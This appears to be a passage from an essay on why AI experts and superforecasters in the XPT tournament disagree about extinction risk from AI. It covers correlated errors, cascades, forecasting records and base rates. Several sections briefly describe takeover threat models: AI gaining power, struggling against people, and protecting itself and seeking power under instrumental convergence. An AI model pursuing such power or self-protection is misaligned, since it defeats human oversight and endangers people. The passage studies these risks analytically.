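XPT participants gave probabilities instead of verdicts, which makes a true cascade less likely. If Carol had to state a probability, she would say 70%. She would have said 93% if her clue had pointed to danger, so Dan could work out which clue she had. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades arise mainly when people choose from a limited set of options, because a freely chosen number usually reveals what each person knows. It adds that people sometimes restrict themselves to round numbers.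 If experts considered only 1%, 5% or 10%, their estimates would not show each other all of their evidence.

Cascades seem more plausible in the decisions people make before they make a forecast, such as whether to study AI risk or sign a public statement about it. These are yes-or-no choices that other people can see. One of Banerjee's examples is academics who work on a topic because it is "hot". Such a cascade could fill a field with people who all think the risk is serious but disagree about its probability.

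### What 30 opinions are worth

Experts whose errors tend to go in the same direction are worth fewer independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If n experts have errors with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent experts is

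n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

If 30 experts' errors have an average pairwise correlation of r = 0.3, their estimates are worth about as much as 3 independent ones, since 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3) is about 3.1. Recruiting more experts hardly helps, because this number can never rise above 1/r, which is about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Independent opinions among 30 experts | Independent opinions among 88 superforecasters | Typical error of 30 experts' combined estimate |
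|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 88 | factor of 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | factor of 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | factor of 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | factor of 7.6 |

The last column is a rough calculation. It treats the experts' answers as spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, which is close to what the XPT found, and averages them on that scale. It also assumes that experts in general are as likely to be too high as too low. The error grows with r because the spread of answers reflects only the mistakes that experts don't share. At r = 0.5, an error by a factor of eight in either direction, as large as the whole gap between the groups, would not be unusual.

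Nobody knows the value of r for extinction, because measuring it would require many forecasts that researchers could compare with outcomes. Broomell and Budescu collect studies from other fields, in which the correlation between experts' judgements was 0.60 for staff at *Time* magazine forecasting its sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. We can't put these figures into the formula as they stand, because they are correlations between the experts' answers, and experts who were all exactly right would also agree perfectly.

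On the XPT's short-run questions, forecasters' errors were at least partly independent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which couldn't have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes. Forecasts of extinction from AI may be less independent, because much of the thinking on that subject goes back to a few authors, while people can look up recent trends for a short-run question in many places.

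Experts' estimates can be highly correlated even if no one copied anyone else. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts form their opinions separately, and the correlation comes largely from similarities among the pieces of information they rely on. Two doctors who have never met will tend to make the same mistake about a patient if both read the same misleading test result.

### How Ord's and Carlsmith's figures travelled

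Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% have spread especially widely. Carlsmith released his report in 2021 and raised his figure to more than 10% in 2022. XPT participants could read both authors' estimates in the tournament's background material and may have anchored on them.

Some participants openly relied on other people's estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about unproductive exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. The superforecaster was partly right, because repeating Ord's number adds no evidence for it. But the book also gives arguments for the number, and calling it an opinion doesn't answer them.

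Participants could also borrow a method. One recalled, without checking notes, that about an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast with their own numbers. This participant suspected that multiplying a chain of steps like his tends to give answers near 5% whoever fills it in, because people drift towards 50% for any step they can't picture clearly. Carlsmith's full argument has six steps, and six steps at about 60% each multiply to just under 5%. Two people could therefore reach nearly the same answer without copying each other's figures, and their agreement would reflect the number of steps more than the risk from AI.

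People who don't specialise in existential risk also cite these figures. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes a table of assessments of the danger, which lists Ord's estimates, a public statement signed by over 350 experts and public figures, and a survey with a median of 5%. The table describes Ord's numbers as probabilities of human extinction, though he defined the risk more broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its claim of a "broad consensus" with the same public statement, another survey result and the opinions of prominent individuals. Readers could easily overcount the evidence in such lists, because someone who signed the statement may also have answered a survey, and may have read Ord before doing either.

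This also weakens Karger's reassurance that the XPT's experts gave estimates similar to those in earlier studies, because the estimates would be similar even if the experts had taken them from the earlier literature.

### Copying or separate agreement?

The experts' answers varied too much for most of them to have copied a single figure, and prominent researchers disagree just as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People interested in the subject don't all give estimates of 5% or 10% either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among the audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60% before the event, though they had chosen to attend and their question differed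 slightly from the one AI researchers were asked.

A more direct test is to compare the estimates of people who read Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked several people to review it, and their estimates for the same event ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%, so reading his argument did not determine their estimates.

One of the lowest estimates came from David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of how effective altruists reason about risk. In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that leading estimates, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, have too little argument behind them. Defenders can reply that Carlsmith set out each step so that critics could attack it, and that his employer paid for the criticism and published it. This is a good answer to the charge that the community protects its figures from scrutiny, but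 a weaker one to the charge that people rely on them uncritically, because most people who repeat "5%" haven't read the reviews.

The best evidence that experts reached the same view independently would come from people who began to worry without the community's influence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, and began to warn the public about extinction only in 2023, after the XPT had ended. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% that year. Neither had built a career on the danger, and both had reasons to hope that their life's work was safe. However, the arguments were easy to find by then, so the same writings that persuaded other worried experts may have persuaded them too. Those arguments did not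 persuade LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them. Famous scientists who become alarmed also get much more news coverage than researchers who look into the question and stay calm.

Ordinary AI researchers' estimates may be more informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. If the same is true of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, many of them had probably never read Ord or Carlsmith, and their median of 5% is hard to explain as copying. The same study finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps people learn something true when they study the subject, or absorb their teachers' opinions, or perhaps only people who are already worried study it.

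The participants' written arguments don't show whether their estimates rest on other experts' work. Karger said that the XPT's discussions of AI catastrophe often centred on how fast AI would progress, whether developers could align it with human values, and whether people would choose to use dangerous systems. Participants could argue about these questions without relying on Ord's 10% estimate. But the questions also resemble the steps in Carlsmith's report. Participants may have borrowed his framework, or they may have just asked the obvious questions.

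The experts' reaction to criticism is more revealing. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that cascades are fragile. People who know that the crowd's verdict rests on very little can change their minds when a small piece of new public evidence appears. The XPT's experts heard months of objections and their median estimate halved, but it was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger attributed the continuing disagreement to strongly held beliefs. That doesn't look like a cascade among people who know they are copying. But the experts could still be mistaking one another's agreement for independent confirmation, and be overconfident as a result.

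Selective reading could have a similar effect. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, cites a review of experiments in which people were almost twice as likely to choose material that agreed with them as material that didn't. Suppose someone picks ten articles that support their view and five that oppose it from a balanced literature, and each article shifts their odds by a factor of 1.5 in the direction it argues for. Their odds end up 7.6 times as high as balanced reading would have made them, which is about the size of the gap between the XPT's two groups. Real readers may be less selective, since many of the experiments used students or online volunteers, and careful people look for opposing arguments. The researcher thinks the bias could push beliefs about AI in either direction, because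 some people want to look forward to a bright future and others like to see themselves as "willing to look doom in the face".

### Superforecasters learn from each other too

Superforecasters are a small community with its own training, habits and friendships. Karger recruited some of them through a forum where they coordinate what to work on next. Many learned to forecast in the same project, which taught them to start with how often similar things have happened. If that is a poor starting point for thinking about AI, it would mislead most of them in the same direction, and having 88 of them would do little to correct the error.

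The superforecasters clearly didn't copy a number from one another, since their answers varied more widely than the experts' did. But people who share a mistaken method can get different results and still all be wrong in the same direction. The quick dismissal of Ord may be an example of such a shared habit. Forecasters who have done well by distrusting confident individuals might reject an opinion about AI before looking at the reasons for it.

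A fair comparison would ask experts and superforecasters the same questions: where they first came across the arguments about AI, whose estimates they had seen and whether they had ever changed their minds. Researchers could then compare well-connected members of each group with people who had similar knowledge or forecasting records but little contact with either community. Copying would become a more serious explanation for the experts' 3% if isolated experts gave much lower estimates than well-connected ones, and for the superforecasters' 0.38% if isolated forecasters gave much higher estimates than members of the forum.

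## What might AI experts know that superforecasters do not?

AI experts predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters did. On four well-known tests, the XPT's experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI later achieved, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. This is a reason to take the experts' 3% more seriously, because AI has to become very capable before it can kill everyone. But different expectations about progress explain only part of the gap. When both groups assumed that AI would transform the world by 2070, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was still three to six times as high as the superforecasters'.

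### The links in the forecast

Four things have to happen before AI can cause extinction. AI must become far more capable than it was in 2022. It must have harmful aims, either because its developers failed to align it with human values or because someone wants to use it to kill. People must give it a great deal of power or fail to stop it from taking power. And it must be able to kill nearly everyone. As in Carlsmith's estimate, multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each given the earlier ones, gives the probability that all four happen.

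The figures in this table are made up, but they multiply to the two groups' medians.

| Link (assuming the links above it) | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable by 2100 | 50% | 84% |
| It has harmful aims | 20% | 34% |
| It gains enough power | 20% | 34% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 19% | 31% |
| **Extinction from AI** | **0.38%** | **3%** |

The two columns never differ by more than a factor of 1.7 on any link, but the results differ by a factor of eight. So knowing a little more about every link could be enough to justify the experts' answer. Being right about only one link would justify much less of the difference. If the higher figure is correct for AI's capabilities and the lower figures are correct for everything else, the chance of extinction is 0.64%, which is far closer to the superforecasters' answer.

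AI experts have the clearest advantage in their knowledge of AI capabilities. One superforecaster who took part in the XPT recalled that many others suspected AI's recent progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Someone in the discussion found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, but could imagine a solution after being told about Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation. Technical knowledge clearly helped in that case, but the superforecaster who mentioned Pearl saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that a forecaster who had studied it wouldn't already know.

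Expertise helps less in judging whether AI would have harmful aims. People who train AI systems know how easily a system can learn something other than what its developers wanted, but in 2022 nobody had experience aligning a system more capable than its developers. Whether people would give such a system power depends partly on business and government. XPT participants with high estimates thought AI would be so efficient that people would put it in charge of critical systems. Those with low estimates thought people would see the danger and regulators would step in. Staff at AI companies know how their employers behave, but they may know less than a civil servant about what regulators will do.

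A reader who discussed the XPT's results online made a strong argument against deferring to AI experts on the later links. An AI trying to destroy humanity would have to win some kind of struggle against people, so forecasting extinction partly means forecasting war and politics. The reader would trust someone who builds language models about what the next model can do, but not about whether an AI could make all-powerful nanomachines within a month. Superforecasters have spent years predicting what armies and governments will do, so on this view they are better judges of how the struggle would end.

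I think this is right about the limits of AI expertise but overrates superforecasters. They earned their records on questions such as whether a country would see protests within the year, which is poor preparation for judging a war between people and machines. Another reader pointed out that most people understand geopolitics passably from the news, but few understood AI that well in 2022, so expertise should add more in AI than in geopolitics. The links also overlap. How much damage an AI could do with a virus depends on how good it is at biology, which AI researchers can help predict even if they know little about how diseases spread.

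### Who predicted AI's progress better?

The best evidence on capabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 review of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. It gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI achievements.

| What AI was tested on | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
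| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **2.5** |

Both groups underestimated AI in all four forecasts, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, someone who had initially trusted both groups equally about AI's progress should now, by Bayes' rule, favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four likelihood ratios. But the results weren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Counting them as a single result gives odds of only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is in between, probably nearer the lower end.

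The experts' advantage on these tests doesn't show up in the overall scores. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

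In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have had the same mixed record. The AI experts may therefore have been merely optimistic about their own field. The climate results don't prove this, because the climate experts were different people, but four good results on AI are not enough to rule it out.

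The experts also forecast the cost of training AI more accurately. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $65 million, while the superforecasters' was $35 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $60 million by one early estimate. For the largest training run in 2030, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. One reader thought even their original forecasts were too low. If so, the experts lost some of their advantage by listening to the superforecasters.

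Other AI experts have done worse than forecasters on the same kind of question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests on which the XPT's experts beat the superforecasters. The forecasters' predictions were too low in 2021 and again in the next contest, but AI experts' predictions were even lower. The XPT's experts may have done better because many of them had thought hard about AI's future, which takes different skills from doing research on today's systems.

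A more recent survey supports that interpretation. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including this survey's, with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, but someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

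Todd, who also forecasts for LEAP, was too cautious as well. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One of Todd's mistakes was thinking of progress in percentage points. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can be a sign of large ones to come.

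Todd's ranking may partly reflect the period it covers. AI improved unusually fast during those 18 months, so whoever made the boldest predictions was likely to rank highest, whatever they knew. Todd had also argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, and chose which forecasts to discuss. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now.

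By 2026 the experts had lost most of their lead over superforecasters in predicting AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, LEAP's panellists predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

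Superforecasters also expected AI to rival them at forecasting earlier than AI experts expected it to. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions. The superforecasters said 2028, and the AI experts said 2030. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. The superforecasters were closer, perhaps because they know how forecasting works and could see how much of it a machine might do.

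### Does accuracy about AI carry over to risk?

Two people can agree on how fast AI is improving and disagree completely about how dangerous it is. Karger and colleagues found that even strong believers in AI risk did not make extreme short-range forecasts in the XPT, and that participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk. But the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about expertise on AI, because the accuracy scores also covered questions on topics such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone could have predicted AI very well and still had an average score.

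Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and were very worried about it. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines became better and cheaper than people at every task. They were good at predicting capabilities. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research problems, they predicted a score of 1.1, and AI scored 1.13. But their forecast for a cybersecurity test was too low, at 62% compared with an actual score of 82%.

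These forecasters were less accurate about the effects of AI's progress. Although they were very worried about AI, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, about three times the actual share.

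Among the 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because some people with long timelines expect AI's test scores to rise just as fast, but think the tests are weak evidence of whether AI can replace human workers. A similar disagreement could separate people with high and low estimates of extinction risk. They might make the same forecast for next year's mathematics test but disagree about how an AI that is very good at mathematics would affect the world.

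The institute's 2023 project with people who disagreed about AI supports this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project's concerned and sceptical participants both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. Their disagreement about extinction is therefore unlikely to come from one side doubting that such AI would arrive this century, though they may have disagreed about how soon it would arrive and how much it would change.

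### How much of the gap is about timelines?

In the exit survey after the XPT, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming AGI by 2070 and, separately, assuming transformative AI by 2070. According to Hadshar, AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or that AI had transformed the world just as profoundly. Transformative AI meant that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year, about five times its usual rate. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered, as did 21 to 23 AI experts, depending on the question.

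| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' 0.225% would have to double about 3.15 times to reach the experts' 2%. Assuming AGI narrows the gap to 2.58 doublings, a reduction of about 18%. Assuming transformative AI narrows it to 1.58 doublings, a reduction of about half. The rest of the gap would have to come from the later links, such as whether AI would have harmful aims and whether anyone could stop it.

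These results have a serious problem, because the question without an assumption asked about extinction caused by AI, while the others asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields, the same as in the row for AGI. Perhaps assuming AGI made no difference, and the estimates rose only because people were also counting nuclear wars and pandemics.

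The same survey provides a check on this that doesn't use the reworded questions. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. If all the risk from AI came from futures in which AGI arrives by then, the superforecasters' 0.225% implies a risk of 1.7% in those futures (0.225 ÷ 0.13), and the experts' 2% implies a risk of 10%. The ratio is 5.8, almost the same as the 6 in the table. This estimate is rough, because AGI could also arrive in 2080 and kill everyone by 2100, and because dividing one median by another isn't exact. But the experts' probability of AGI by 2070 was only about 1.5 times the superforecasters', which is too small a difference to explain much of the gap in their estimates of extinction risk.

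The same calculation for transformative AI makes timelines look more important. The superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 15%, so the implied risks are 5.9% and 13%, a ratio of 2.3. But the AI experts' answers about transformative AI are inconsistent. When asked for the chance of 15% growth in a year by 2100, without calling it transformative AI, they gave a median of 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date can't have a lower probability. Some experts probably answered with their usual idea of transformative AI in mind and ignored the definition. So I would put more weight on the estimate of about a fifth than on the estimate of a half. With so few experts, either estimate could change a good deal if two or three people changed their answers.

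The median expert across all fields gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2070, while the median AI expert gave 20%. If knowing about AI made people expect AGI by then, the specialists in biology, climate and nuclear weapons should have given lower estimates than the specialists in AI.

### Explosive growth and the date of advanced AI

In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters seemed to disagree greatly about AI's effect on the economy. The AI experts' median forecast was a 25% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2100, while the superforecasters' was 2.75%. But only five AI experts had answered. In the exit survey, which 23 AI experts and 78 superforecasters answered, the medians were 5% and 3%. Because the gap shrank from ninefold to less than twofold when more people answered, this disagreement is an unreliable explanation for the gap in extinction estimates.

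The groups also differed on when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar reports a median of 2046 among nine AI experts and 2060 among just over 30 superforecasters. Advanced AI here meant a single system that could pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The 14-year difference is small compared with the forecasters' 90% ranges, which ran from 2029 to 2100 for the typical expert and from 2035 to 2120 for the typical superforecaster.

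The two groups made fairly similar forecasts of the technical trends used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* feeds each group's forecasts into a model by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that estimates when developers will be able to train AI to human level on tasks that would transform the economy. The median date was 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The estimated chance of reaching this point by 2070 was 65% with the experts' inputs and 53% with the superforecasters'. But when the exit survey asked both groups directly about transformative AI by 2070, the experts gave it a 16% chance and the superforecasters 3.75%.

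The ratio between the groups is therefore 1.2 in the model and 4.3 in their own answers. Some of that difference must come from the definitions, because AI could match people on important tasks without making the economy grow by 15% in a year. Even so, the difference suggests that the superforecasters had fewer doubts about trends in AI than about their effects on the world. Economists, as well as AI engineers, have some useful knowledge about those effects.

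Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom will have declared by 2030 that AGI exists, which will provide another test of timelines. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, though again only five AI experts answered.

### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

AI experts might also have learned specific arguments about why advanced AI would be dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field that tested who knew these arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. All had graduate-level training, professional experience or published work in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

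Many of them didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves and gain power. 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

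People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

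Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. If so, superforecasters who had never studied AI safety might have given higher estimates after learning what the XPT's experts knew. But worry may also have led people to the research, and worried people invented much of its vocabulary. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who know what a reproduction number is are probably more likely to worry about epidemics. A correlation between knowing the terms and holding the belief therefore doesn't show whether the belief is true.

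The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They knew the vocabulary far better than anyone else, too. Even ten such people among 111 can produce a noticeable correlation, so a result for academics alone would be more informative. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer a survey about AI safety.

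Field ran a small experiment that could have separated these explanations. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that people dismiss the danger only because nobody has told them about it, since reading for less than five minutes is very different from studying a subject for years.

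The survey also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself, including some of the statistics behind it. Their worry therefore probably didn't come from a better understanding of how to build AI.

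## Do base rates pull superforecasters' estimates too low?

Base rates probably did pull the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Projecting humanity's survival record forward gives a risk of about 0.03% for the next century, but the median among the XPT's superforecasters was 0.38%, so they didn't simply do that. AI's history is more likely to have misled them, because decades of disappointment suggested that AI would stay weak for a long time. But the typical AI expert in 2022 didn't expect AGI soon either, so this mistake explains little of the gap between the two groups.

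### Why expecting little change wins tournaments

Forecasters who start from base rates do well in ordinary tournaments because most questions cover a short period. In one competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' full report on the institute's 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. In seven months, most presidents stay in office and most borders stay where they are. A status-quo prior, the starting assumption that things will go on much as they have, is therefore usually right.

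Suppose a tournament has 100 questions about whether something will change, and ten of the changes happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). One who overreacts to the news and says 40% every time gets 0.18, but one who says 0% every time gets 0.10. Expecting too little change hurts a forecaster's score much less than expecting too much, so a superforecaster's record can't rule out a habit of underrating rare upheavals.

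The same assumption is much less safe over longer periods. Something with a 2% chance of changing in any one year has a 79% chance of changing at least once between 2022 and 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from base rates, at least on some types of question. But the experts were far less accurate over 25 years than over two years or less.

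The sceptics in the 2023 project, nine of whom were superforecasters, expected change to be slow even after AI became powerful. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, although both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, compared with the concerned group's 43%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

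### What the survival record implies

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Start by treating every probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on n trials in which the event didn't occur. The average of p is now

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3,002 chance, or 0.03%, of extinction in the next century. The superforecasters' estimate for AI alone, 0.38%, is more than ten times that. A person would arrive at about 0.38% by giving the experts a 12% chance of being right about AI and otherwise relying on the survival record.

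The superforecasters' estimates also rose too steeply over time to have come from a fixed rate. With a constant yearly risk, extinction by 2100 would be about ten times as likely as extinction by 2030, because the period is about ten times as long. But their median for 2100 was 3,800 times their median for 2030. They evidently expected AI to become much more dangerous, but later than the experts did. Some may have relied more heavily on the past, since at least a tenth of them gave a figure more than a thousand times lower than the survival record implies.

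Laplace's rule probably overstates the natural risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate which yearly risks are compatible with how long humanity has survived. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of one in 14,000, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of the species' age, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of one in 87,000 would have given humans a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably below that. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers this second limit to one in 870,000.

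Added up from 2022 to 2100, the three yearly limits each give a total: 0.56%, 0.09% and 0.009%. Both groups in the XPT put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, which is below all three. Their estimate is equivalent to about one in two million a year, roughly the rate at which mammal species have died out in the fossil record.

One objection is that humans could only ever have found a record of survival, because an extinct species can't study its past. The long record might therefore reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. Suppose this takes a million years on average, while the yearly risk of extinction is one in 1,000. Nearly every such species would die out first. The few that succeed would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years,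 and so would find a very short record. Humans found one of at least 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against such a high risk.

If a single lucky step leads to science, correcting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would become worthless only if science always took almost exactly as long to develop as it did for humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

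A bigger weakness of the survival record is that it covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Humans spent nearly all of those 300,000 years without any technology that could have killed everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Even natural threats may have become more dangerous. *Extinction of the human species* cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limits ignore how natural disasters might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

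### Which past cases resemble AI?

Several XPT teams mentioned AI's history of hype when summarising their members' reasons for low estimates. One team noted that AI had missed its predicted dates before, another cited bold claims by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that hadn't come true, and a third thought AI experts had a record of extreme optimism. One superforecaster in the tournament found this scepticism easy to understand, because AI had looked about 30 years away for 75 years. But they thought the field had switched from overstating its progress to understating it, though they admitted that such a quick switch would be unusual.

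Failed predictions of disaster are another natural comparison. A sceptic in the 2023 project mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would break down at the start of 2000. Even one of the concerned participants listed among the sceptics' best arguments that the case for extinction from AI takes many steps, uses vague concepts such as "intelligence" and lacks direct evidence, and that arguments of this kind have often been wrong.

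This comparison is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be here to count one that had come true. Predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, because survivors can check them. But a warning that people act on may still look like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing old software before 2000, so the lack of major failures that New Year doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary.

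The concerned group preferred to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Several other human species also disappeared, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. On this view, humanity should expect trouble as soon as AI is far more capable than people.

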